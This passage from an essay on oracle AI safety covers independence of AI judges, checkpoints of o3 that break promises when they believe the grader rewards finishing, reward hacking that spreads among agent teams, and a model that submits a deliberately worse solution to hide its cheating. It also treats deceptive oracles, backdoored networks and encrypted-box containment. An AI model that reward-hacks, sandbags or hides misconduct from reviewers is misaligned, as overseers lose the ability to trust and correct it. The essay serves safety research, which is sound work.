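Choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee independence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an auditor from Google's Gemma family shared at least as many errors with a Qwen judge as other Qwen models did. But some pairs do differ. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 among a group of other models.

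The builders would have to measure the correlation for their own oracles, on questions like those they plan to ask. They may also gain from including weaker models. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six of the strongest, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The larger group's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than the majority vote of just GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok, because the small models made more mistakes.

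Weaker models are also poor at grading a stronger one's work. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers as the key for grading others. A model used this way accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it could not credit a correct answer to a question it had got wrong. An oracle's best answers are likely to be to questions its checkers would have got wrong, so a laboratory that relies on weaker AI to check them may reject the correct answers it most needs.

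### Whether models aim to be right or to please the grader

An oracle that has learned to satisfy its grader will give correct answers as long as the grader can recognize them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this motive in versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. None of these versions had gone through safety training.

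A model that serves its developers behaves the same as one that serves its grader whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. A model that serves its developers should follow the leadership in both cases, whereas a reward-seeking model should follow the grader.

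In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, although it could not complete its task without the tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often each copy broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
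| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

During training, the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version looked very honest when it believed that honesty was to its advantage.

To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known party. The method identified the right party each time on short programming tasks. They also tried it on an open model from OpenAI that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. In a choice between two programming styles, the gap in the grader's favor was 86 points for this model and 33 for the original model.

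The results show that ordinary training can produce a model whose honesty depends on what it predicts the grader will reward. They don't measure how often the finished o3 lies, because its safety training came later. The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, which were mostly programming.

Random checks would work fairly well on an oracle like this, as long as it believed that a competent person might examine any answer. It would have no hidden plan to protect and a strong reason to be accurate. But on questions whose answers nobody can check, its best strategy would be to give whatever answer the grader would find convincing. For example, if the laboratory's director has a favorite theory of AI safety, the oracle may report more and more evidence for it, whether or not the theory is right.

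### Cheating that spreads between agents

Work on teams of AI agents also supports Armstrong's rule that the oracles must not communicate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report any task they could not complete properly.

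In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier work. Among those who could see that a teammate had cheated and passed the automatic check, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat did not stop it from influencing later agents. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record.

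The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The percentages may not carry over to other work, because about four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test.

These systems were agents, but a laboratory could easily create similar conditions for its oracles. To save time, it might show each oracle a file of earlier questions and answers, noting which answers the staff accepted. If an accepted answer cleverly evaded the question, the other oracles would learn how to do the same and that the staff don't object. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

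Other experiments support resetting an oracle between questions. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. An oracle's users should also be careful about telling it exactly which test its answer has to pass. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents that worked in teams, had an empty record and had not read that sentence.

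### Practicing on chess oracles

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to practice with dishonest oracles before a powerful one exists. A player gets advice from a far stronger chess program. The program tries to make the player either win or lose, and the player knows only the probability of each. The probabilities are set so that the player would do better ignoring all the advice than following all of it.

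Miller and colleagues wanted to train the player and both kinds of oracle by having programs play millions of games, and then let humans take the player's place. They hoped to learn how likely an oracle must be to be friendly before its advice is worth hearing, and whether longer messages or the chance to ask questions would help. The oracle approach would look less promising if the best players ignored any oracle with less than a 40% chance of being friendly than if their cutoff were 20%.

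A hostile oracle has to recommend moves that look good and fail later, because the player would stop listening if it recommended obvious blunders. Because hostile oracles exist, a friendly oracle may have to pass over the strongest move if it looks strange, and suggest a weaker one that the player will trust. The same could happen with safety theory if careful readers would reject the best theory as suspicious.

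Miller and colleagues use a game with doors to show when an oracle can earn trust. The player opens two doors and gets advice before each. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle points to the great prize first. A hostile oracle would never reveal the great prize, so a player who finds it by following the first piece of advice can trust the second.

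Now they add a trap that goes off only if the player opens its door second, and that does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle will gladly give up the prize to be trusted on the second door, so finding the prize no longer proves anything. Suppose there are 100 doors, the small prize is worth 2, the trap costs 100, and the oracle has a 90% chance of being friendly. After finding the great prize, a player who follows the second piece of advice can expect

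$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-100) = -8.2$$

Opening one of the other 99 doors at random gives an average of $(2-100)/99$, or about $-1$. The player should ignore the oracle, even though it is probably friendly and has just given excellent advice. For the same reason, a long record of good answers to routine questions is weak evidence that the oracle will answer a decisive question well.

A few moves can also decide a chess game. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a strong chess program chose when to help a weaker one. With a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5, one well-timed move raised the weaker program's average score from 0.51 to as much as 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. The experiment measured help, not sabotage, but a hostile adviser could also give honest advice for most of the game and make one bad suggestion at the right moment.

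Zane (2023) describes the first game in *Deception Chess*, a version of the idea that people tried in 2023 with human advisers. The player faced the chess program Komodo 12 with three advisers, and an outsider had randomly assigned one to be honest and two to be deceptive. This is harder than Miller and colleagues' main version because the advisers can argue with each other and most of them are lying, but easier because human advisers are much closer to the player's level than a superhuman oracle would be. Practice with either version might make people overconfident, and Miller and colleagues warn that beating a chess oracle doesn't mean someone can safely handle a powerful general one.

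### True answers that mislead and help that is deliberately weak

An oracle can deceive people by leaving out evidence, even if all its answers are true. Suppose ten experiments have tested whether a training method makes models more honest, and only four found an improvement. When a laboratory asks for evidence about the method, the oracle accurately describes those four and omits the other six. A spot check of its statements would find no errors, but the laboratory would think the evidence for the method was stronger than it is.

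The staff can make this harder by asking questions that turn an omission into a lie. "How many experiments have tested this method, and how many found no improvement?" has a definite answer that they can check. They can also ask another oracle for the best case against the method. Miller and colleagues suggest letting a friendly and a hostile oracle debate in front of the player, so that each has a reason to mention what the other leaves out. These methods work less well in a new field, where the staff may not know enough to think of the right follow-up question and two oracles might have the same reason to withhold information.

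Even an oracle on its users' side might not tell them everything. Mattsson and colleagues point out that a well-informed oracle would base its advice on how people are likely to respond. An oracle whose goal is for a defender to beat an attacker might mislead both if that would help the defender in the long run. People who want candid answers have to make candor part of the oracle's goal, because an oracle that aims only for good results for them may decide they are better off not knowing the truth.

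Deliberately weak research help is even harder to detect. An oracle that didn't want people to solve the alignment problem could offer correct but mediocre ideas, leave out a promising approach, or say that it doesn't know. None of these would show up in a check for errors. Models can already adjust how good their work looks. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, in which a model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was hiding its cheating, but an oracle could use the same skill to hide how much it knows.

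Researchers could look for weak help by giving the oracle research problems that people have recently solved but not yet published. If it solves 70% of the problems in chip design and 30% of those in AI safety, it may be holding back on safety, or the safety problems may be harder. To find out which, researchers could adapt the method of contrastive beliefs, which Højmark and colleagues expect to be useful for studying tendencies other than reward-seeking. The researchers would teach one copy of the oracle that its graders reward brilliant safety research, and another copy that its graders reward mediocre safety research. A large difference in the quality of the copies' safety research would show that the weaker copy could have done better.

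Testing an oracle on problems that people have already solved can reveal only whether it is hiding abilities that people also have. An oracle that matched the best human researchers and hid any ability beyond that would pass the test. Its owners would still get good research quickly and cheaply, but they could easily mistake that research for the best the oracle could do.

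## Asking for a theory of safe AI

If people had a confined oracle and some way of checking its answers, they could ask it for a theory of friendliness. The theory would consist of definitions, theorems and claims about real systems, and people would have to check each kind in a different way.

### Definitions, theorems and claims about real systems

Suppose an oracle defines deception as an AI telling its operators something that it has marked as false in its memory. People can test this definition by thinking of cases. An AI that keeps no such marks could tell any lie without "deceiving" anybody, so the definition is bad. A computer can work out what follows from a definition, but it can't check that the definition captures what people meant by the word. Another AI could give an opinion on that, but people would have to decide whether to trust it.

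A proof shows that a theorem follows from definitions and assumptions. The definition above immediately implies that an AI with no marks in its memory never deceives its operators. A computer would accept the proof of this theorem, but the theorem would be worthless.

Claims about real systems, such as "The network in our data center keeps no such marks", connect the mathematics to a machine. People would check these claims by inspecting the system and running experiments. But experiments cover only a sample of situations, and people can't safely try the ones that worry them most, such as giving a possibly hostile AI real power.

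A reader in *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* advised asking for any proof of friendliness both in English and in a form that a machine can check. People need the English version to understand what the oracle has proved. They also have to check that the two versions match, because a valid proof about a weak notion of safety could come with an English summary that overstates what was proved.

### The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

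AI systems can now supply theorems, including very deep ones. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function $\zeta$, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed, and it fits on one line:

$$\text{If } \zeta(s) = 0 \text{ and } s \text{ is not } -2, -4, -6, \ldots, \text{ then the real part of } s \text{ is } \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. They had worked on the problem for about six weeks, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language with a small kernel that checks that every step follows from a few logical axioms. OpenAI had put another major result into Lean that September, a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem about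 the equations of fluid flow, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported.

Within a day of Alpöge's release, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Their checks, and those of the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, covered several ways in which a computer-checked proof can go wrong:

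1. A proof can be valid but prove something weaker than people wanted. The checkers used two comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was identical to the statement already in Mathlib, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Mathematicians had written that statement well before the proof existed, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*.
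2. A proof can add its own conclusion as an axiom. Sutherland found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.
3. The checking program can have a bug. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, and two of these have formal proofs of their own that they can't accept an incorrect one.
4. A proof file can contain malicious code. The checkers therefore also worked from an inert copy, which Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes as isolated from any such code in the original files.

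All of this would apply to an oracle, since a proof is only text. A proof checker would also ease the problem of letting a long answer out of the box, because no person has to read the 17 million lines. The checker processes them and reports in one bit whether they are valid. The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt said that no human understands the Riemann proof yet. People could likewise rely on a safety theorem without understanding its proof, as long as they understood its definitions and assumptions.

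Mathematicians had an agreed, precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years before anyone proved it, but there is no agreed statement of friendliness. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that a program can run without answering the intended question if someone has weakened the question. An oracle that supplies both the definition and the proof can weaken the definition at will. It might prove that every AI meeting a list of twelve conditions is safe, when no AI could meet all twelve. The theorem would be true and every checker would accept it, but it would apply to no AI. People should therefore settle the definition before they ask for the proof.

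### Faults in mathematical software

Not all mathematical software is as strict as Lean. Sarma and Hay, who treat such programs as small oracles for mathematics, describe a computer algebra system that gave $x = 1$ as the solution of an equation that has no meaning there. A simple equation of this kind is

$$\frac{(x-1)^2}{x-1} = 0$$

At $x = 1$ the left side is 0/0. The system simplified the fraction before solving, which turned the equation into $x - 1 = 0$. Each part of the program worked as intended, but nobody had specified exactly what one part could assume about the other's output.

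Another fault appears in a rule that every calculus student learns:

$$\int x^n \, dx = \frac{x^{n+1}}{n+1}$$

The rule fails at $n = -1$, where the correct answer is $\ln x$. A system that derives the general formula and then substitutes $-1$ divides by zero.

Faults like these could spread. Sarma and Hay describe a proof that $n^5 \le 5^n$ for every whole number from 5 upward, in which the theorem prover Isabelle handled the overall logic and the algebra system Maple multiplied out $(x+1)^5$. Neither program could have managed the proof alone, but the result is only as reliable as Maple. In a long safety proof, a wrong simplification near the beginning could undermine everything after it, and a hostile AI that knew about the fault could build an argument that relies on it.

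Sarma and Hay suggested marking each step that relied on an algebra system, or building the algebra inside a theorem prover that proves every simplification. Lean has had bugs too, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, so people have written its kernel in several programming languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others. For pure mathematics, the worry that Sarma and Hay raised in 2017 has largely gone, provided the whole proof passes through such a kernel.

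### Five requests, from safest to most ambitious

People don't have to ask for the whole theory at once. They could ask an oracle to:

1. find errors in an argument that people have written
2. prove a lemma (a minor theorem used to prove bigger ones) that people have stated
3. list counterexamples to a definition
4. propose definitions
5. deliver a whole theory

Further down the list, the oracle makes more of the choices and people have more to judge. The energy limit from *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* is a useful toy example. Suppose researchers define an AI as safe if it uses at most 100 kWh to answer a question, including the energy used by any programs it starts.

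One researcher argues that if two AIs are safe by this definition, it must also be safe to run one after the other on the same question. The oracle refutes this by pointing out that each could use 60 kWh, making 120 kWh in total. Anyone can check the sum, and if the oracle had been wrong, the researcher would have lost only a few minutes. The greater danger is that the oracle finds nothing wrong with a bad argument and people treat this as approval.

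The researchers then state a lemma. Each program gets an energy budget, which has to cover its own work and the budgets of any programs it starts. They ask the oracle to prove that a program with a budget of $b$, together with all its descendants, never uses more than $b$. The proof goes one generation at a time. A program that starts no others uses at most $b$. A program that spends $s$ on its own work can hand out at most $b - s$, and its descendants use no more than they receive, so the total is at most

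$$s + (b - s) = b$$

A computer can check the lemma for any number of generations. The lemma rules out an AI getting around its budget by creating another AI to do the rest of the work. But it assumes that every program keeps to its budget, which is a claim about real machines. It also doesn't cover an AI that gets a person to do the work.

Next, the researchers ask for counterexamples to the definition:

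| Case | By the definition | In people's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| An AI uses 0.1 kWh to email a stranger instructions for making a deadly virus | Safe | Dangerous |
| An AI uses 5,000 kWh to forecast the weather | Unsafe | Harmless |
| An AI recommends a train, and the train uses 2,000 kWh | Unclear, because the train may or may not count | Harmless |

The last case reflects a reader's objection in the thread that any action, however tiny, eventually affects the world by more than 100 kWh.

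No computer can fill in the right-hand column, but people can judge one case at a time, and they often agree about a case even when they can't agree on a definition. The oracle could still leave out the case that matters most. The list also shows how to cause harm while passing a safety test, so the researchers should be careful about who sees it.

Finally, the researchers ask for a better definition. The oracle proposes that an AI is safe if it can produce only text, and nobody else sees it until a trained reviewer approves it. This definition classifies all three cases correctly, since no sensible reviewer would approve the virus instructions. It fails in a case that isn't in the table, where the AI writes a false report so convincing that the reviewer approves it.

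Testing proposals against known cases can't rule this out. Suppose people have judged 20 cases, and there are 30 more that they haven't thought of. The number of ways to classify the other 30 as safe or unsafe is

$$2^{30} \approx 1.07 \text{ billion}$$

and all of them agree with people on the first 20. Most would need absurdly complicated definitions, but a hostile oracle needs only one that looks natural. People can defend themselves by going back up the list. They can ask another oracle for counterexamples to the new definition, judge those, and ask for proofs that the definition has consequences they want.

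An oracle that delivers a whole theory gives people the definitions, the theorems and the claims about real systems all at once, and a brilliant proof may lead them to look less closely at the definition it rests on. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) argues that fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that will do all the remaining research is the last alignment work humans do, and that AI is either aligned or it isn't. This is a strong objection to handing over the research without supervising it. It is a weaker objection to using an oracle whose theory people study before they apply it, but it is just as strong if they can't tell a good theory from a bad one.

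### Predicting what researchers would write

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* allows one possible exception, for an AI that faithfully simulates humans as it works, because people would still be contributing in a sense. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask an oracle, had already drawn proposals along these lines.

Wei Dai proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best future posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish their work. A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. If the answer stays hidden, researchers write their posts as usual and readers vote on them. A program then scores the oracle on how closely its predictions resemble the most popular posts.

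This scheme is attractive because people only have to define "what these researchers would publish", which can be observed later, rather than define friendliness or write a reward for discovering it. If the oracle predicts well, the researchers can read years of their own future work in an afternoon. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020), Armstrong gave Wei Dai the prize for the counterfactual oracle and wrote that the best suggestions had the oracle report what humans would have achieved if they had done the work.

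The oracle would predict popular posts, though, and researchers can all approve of the same mistaken idea. Wei Dai also noted that the oracle might learn to write text that fools the scoring program, in which case people would need a simpler way to measure similarity.

An early experiment with a language model showed how literally a predictor can take such a request. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote an essay explaining that there is no single solution, as a real document with that title probably would. When they presented the title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. It had predicted a document that claims to solve the problem, which is much easier than solving it.

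A more accurate predictor creates a worse problem, because its predictions could reproduce posts that another AI wrote to manipulate readers. One participant in Armstrong's contest raised this possibility. Wei Dai suggested predicting a research team's private forum instead. That would keep out an AI that posts in public, but not one that has taken over the team's computers or persuaded the researchers to adopt its ideas.

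Hubinger and colleagues explain why ambitious requests make this more likely. They compare it to seeing an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players were almost certainly human, but by 2022 they were almost certainly machines. Let $r$ be the chance that human researchers would write a certain text within a year, and $h$ the chance that a hostile AI would write it. If the text appears, the chance that it came from the hostile AI is

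$$\frac{h}{h + r}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $h$ is 0.1%. If people ask for a useful lemma that researchers have a 50% chance of finding, only 0.2% of such predictions come from the hostile AI. If they ask for a complete theory of safe AI, which researchers have a 0.01% chance of finishing in a year, 91% do. Even an honest oracle with no goals would then predict a deceptive theory, because a hostile AI is the most likely source of a complete theory so soon.

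This would be dangerous even if the oracle were not superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust a human researcher who was trying hard to write what a hostile superintelligence would write.

Looking further ahead gives the researchers more time, but also gives someone more time to build a hostile AI. To reduce that risk, people could ask what researchers would write if a disaster had destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or after a nuclear war that some safety researchers survived. But the oracle can never rule out that a hostile AI already exists, so a sufficiently improbable request will still lead it to predict one.

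People could also divide the research into many small requests. If each has a 0.2% chance of returning a hostile AI's work, they should expect about one such answer in 500. They can't safely build on the answers by feeding them back in, because a year's research is less likely to appear overnight than over a year. If it does appear overnight, a hostile AI is again the likelier author.

A contest participant with the username cousin_it found another way for a hostile AI to reach the present. In this proposal, people promise that if the oracle's answer stays hidden, they will spend a week watching events and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle predicts that message. If next week's message can include what next week's oracle predicts, and so on, 52 links bring back advice from a year ahead. But a hostile AI that arises at any point can write the message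 from then on, and use it to get people to build such an AI sooner. If the chance of one arising is 0.1% a week, the chance over the whole chain is

$$1 - 0.999^{52} \approx 5\%$$

cousin_it concluded that people shouldn't use oracles that can send long messages. Wei Dai thought this too sweeping, since such an oracle might still be the best option in some circumstances. The hostile AI would also have to spend effort in its own world to influence a different one, in which people had read the oracle's answer, and it might see no reason to. The discussion produced a partial remedy. Whenever an answer about the next $N$ days stays hidden, people stop using oracles for $N$ days. The oracle is then always predicting a period without other oracles, so nobody can relay messages from further ahead. A hostile AI that arises within the $N$ days can still get through.

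Hubinger and colleagues argue that the method works only if the future was already going to be free of hostile AI, unless people can word their requests so that the oracle doesn't predict one. The most cautious remedy they consider is to ask only for work that people would be likely to produce anyway, which suits lemmas and error-finding much better than a complete theory. They are more hopeful themselves, and call carefully chosen requests the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from such models, though they think it essentially impossible to safely get work beyond the ability of any conceivable human society this way. They doubted that computer-checked proofs could fix the method, because people know how to state very few of the things they want in a form that a computer can verify. The 2026 proofs have made verification far more useful for mathematics, but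 they haven't made definitions any easier to verify.

### Work that only human judgment can check

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the alignment work that AI might take over into empirical research, conceptual research and direct work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments. Conceptual research means working out what people are aiming for, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct work means making a particular AI more aligned, for instance by examining its training data. Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering.

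He expects empirical research to be automated without special effort, because it takes nearly the same skills as making AI more capable. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress to train on. He counts designing tests and measures as conceptual, although researchers usually do it alongside their experiments. An AI could therefore become very good at raising a score for honesty without anyone knowing whether the score measured honesty.

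An oracle asked for a theory would be doing conceptual research. Proofs are an exception to Cotton-Barratt's point about signals, because a computer can immediately check whether a proof is valid. But choosing what to prove is as hard to score as any other conceptual work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports successes on problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, but cautions that these successes may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

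*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that this gap could lead to disaster even if the AI isn't plotting anything. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear standard. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge, because neither training nor review will correct the mistakes.

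One such task is deciding how much an experiment reveals about the property that people care about. Another is combining many pieces of evidence into an estimate of whether the next AI is safe. In an example from the paper, an AI writes ten papers, and each is evidence that its successor isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose the chance of a hidden goal starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall by a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and the chance drops to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rest on the same theory of how AIs behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers reveal nothing. The chance of a hidden goal is then

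$$0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \approx 0.10$$

or a hundred times higher, even though no single paper contains an error.

Bowkis and colleagues write about AI agents, but most of this applies to an oracle, which would also give people arguments and evidence to weigh. Using an oracle sparingly avoids part of the problem, because people won't have thousands of papers to review in a hurry.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

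Optimists reply that people don't need to produce a theory of safe AI to recognize one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is correct. Hubinger and colleagues, writing about whether a model could recognize its own output, expected judging to be easier than generating in general, because many problems are like this. They noted that some may be the reverse. Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, after generations of mathematicians had failed, and checking the result took a day.

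Definitions, unlike proofs, are often harder to check than to write. "An AI is safe if it never harms anyone" takes seconds to write, but finding everything wrong with it could take years. The optimists are right about proofs, and largely right about errors and counterexamples, where the oracle points to something specific that people can examine. They have much less support for their view of definitions and whole theories, which people most want from the oracle.

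Scientists have also misjudged theories in the past. Bowkis and colleagues mention the aether, an invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. They could correct the mistake because it killed nobody and they could keep testing. If a mistaken theory of safe AI leads people to release a dangerous system, they may not get the chance to correct the theory.

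Training an oracle on the answers that reviewers approve makes its errors harder for them to catch. Suppose its first 100 wrong answers contain 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 20% of the subtle ones. They approve 9 obvious errors and 8 subtle ones, so 47% of the approved errors are subtle. If training on the approved answers gives the next 100 errors that same mix, the reviewers will approve about 43 of them instead of 17, and 88% of those will be subtle. The oracle doesn't have to intend to mislead the reviewers for this to happen, because their approvals select for errors they can't see.

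AI may also make errors that reviewers have not learned to expect. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a test for secret plotting and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Few human researchers would do this, so few reviewers would look for it. A theory for superhuman AI might also depend on concepts that no human can follow. A computer could still check a formal proof, but people would have to take any other kind of argument on trust.

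A common answer is to break a hard judgment into easier ones. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue about a claim until their disagreement comes down to a single step, which a person judges. This works well when the claim follows logically from its parts. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts will be fuzzy too, and that existing methods have no good way to recombine probabilities that depend on one another, as with the ten papers.

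Proposed experiments would measure how well people can judge research. In one, non-experts would assess research in a field where experts know the right answers, with and without an AI's help. In another, one team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would use an AI to help find them. A laboratory could run both experiments before asking an oracle for any theory, to see which kinds of error its reviewers miss.

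## Asking for the design of a safe AI

When the paperclip manufacturer reworded his question to ask for a method he would be willing to use, the oracle gave him a dangerous design that looked harmless. The new wording made matters worse because he would approve a bad design whose faults he couldn't see as readily as a good one.

This can happen even if the oracle isn't hostile. If it ranks designs by how many paperclips they would produce and skips the ones he would refuse to build, it will return the most productive design whose danger he fails to notice.

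### Why a design is harder to trust than a fact

If an oracle gives the wrong melting point for steel, someone can discover the error by melting some steel. A design for an AI is harder to test because it has to work in every situation the AI will meet, including ones that arise only because the AI exists, and because the AI keeps acting after people stop watching it.

Testing misses some faults. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone who supplies a finished network can also hide a back door in it that is extremely hard to detect without knowing what triggers it. An oracle that hands over a trained network would be well placed to do this.

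Even if an Oracle AI designs a system honestly, the system's test results can stop being valid when conditions change. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only on roads like those in the test. Once other drivers get used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the earlier result would no longer apply.

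Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a deeper theory of why bridges stand up, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI designs to have the same kind of theoretical support.

### A design that comes with a proof

Instead of relying on his own approval, the manufacturer could demand a proof. The procedure would go like this:

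1. People write a specification. They also write a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the machine affects its surroundings.
2. The oracle returns a design, with a proof that the design meets the specification if the world model is correct.
3. A short program checks every step of the proof.
4. If the proof passes, people get the design. If it fails, they delete the design and the proof without reading either.

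The last rule takes discipline to follow because people may be curious to see what the oracle tried, but a rejected design could contain a message to its readers.

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of code written by people can check such a proof, and people need to understand only those lines. They don't have to trust the oracle or understand the design. Finding the proof may be enormously difficult, but the oracle does that work, and the Riemann proof shows how long and deep a proof AI can now supply.

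But a checking error would do more harm here than with the Riemann proof. It would lead people to switch on a dangerous machine, rather than leave mathematicians believing a false theorem for a while.

### Christiano's encrypted box

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano (2010) described an early version of this procedure. He imagined Hal, a self-improving AI that is probably indifferent to people but clever enough to design a friendly AI. He assumed that researchers could already write an "arbiter", a program that recognizes at least some friendly AIs. He worried that just running Hal might be dangerous, since a computer gives off heat and radiation, and nobody knows what a superintelligence could do with them.

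Christiano's solution was homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A weak code shows the idea. The owner of some secret numbers multiplies each by 7, so 3 becomes 21 and 5 becomes 35. A stranger who doesn't know the key adds the encrypted numbers and gets 56. The owner divides by 7 and gets 8, the correct sum, although the stranger never saw a 3, a 5 or an 8. Real schemes are far harder to break and can run any program. Craig Gentry had found the first such scheme shortly before Christiano wrote.

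Christiano's box works as follows:

1. People encrypt Hal and run it in encrypted form.
2. Hal produces a design for an AI, which is also encrypted, and people destroy Hal.
3. The arbiter examines the design in encrypted form. People decrypt one bit of the result, which is either a pass or a fail.
4. After a fail, they do nothing. After a pass, they run the new AI in encrypted form and decrypt only its output.

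If Hal could affect the outside world in a way that a computer could detect, someone could use that effect to tell Hal's encrypted run from that of a harmless program, which would break the encryption. The box is therefore as strong as the mathematical assumption behind the encryption, as long as the key stays secret. Christiano worried that the machine doing the decryption might leak traces of the key as radiation.

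Encrypted computation takes roughly a thousand to a million times as much work as ordinary computation, so what Hal could compute in an hour without encryption would take between six weeks and 114 years on the same hardware.

Most objections in the comments were about the arbiter rather than the encryption. Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that people would ever be able to build a hostile superintelligence and prove that a mind it had designed was friendly, yet be unable to build a friendly AI themselves. He had been thinking about proofs for trusted programmers who start with a fairly simple AI. Each proof would show that the next change to the AI's code preserved the programmers' good intentions. Such proofs can't show whether a finished mind from an enemy had good intentions to begin with.

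Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the real question was whether people could express friendliness in a formal language. He also argued that any theory of friendliness would provide an arbiter for some class of programs. If Yudkowsky's approach worked, for instance, the arbiter could accept any AI that came with a list of the proven changes that produced it from an AI already known to be friendly. This is a good answer to the claim that no arbiter could exist. But it requires a friendly AI to start from, so Hal could only improve a friendly AI, not provide the first one.

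Another reader wrote that the problem "isn't proving the theorems, it's choosing the axioms". This is still true, because there is no agreed definition of safety to give the arbiter.

The arbiter also has to be nearly perfect at rejecting dangerous designs, because Hal may search for any it would accept. Rejecting a good design only wastes people's time. If an arbiter wrongly passes one dangerous design in a billion, human inventors who submitted a thousand dangerous designs would almost certainly never get one through. But a machine that considered a trillion dangerous designs before submitting anything would find about a thousand that pass.

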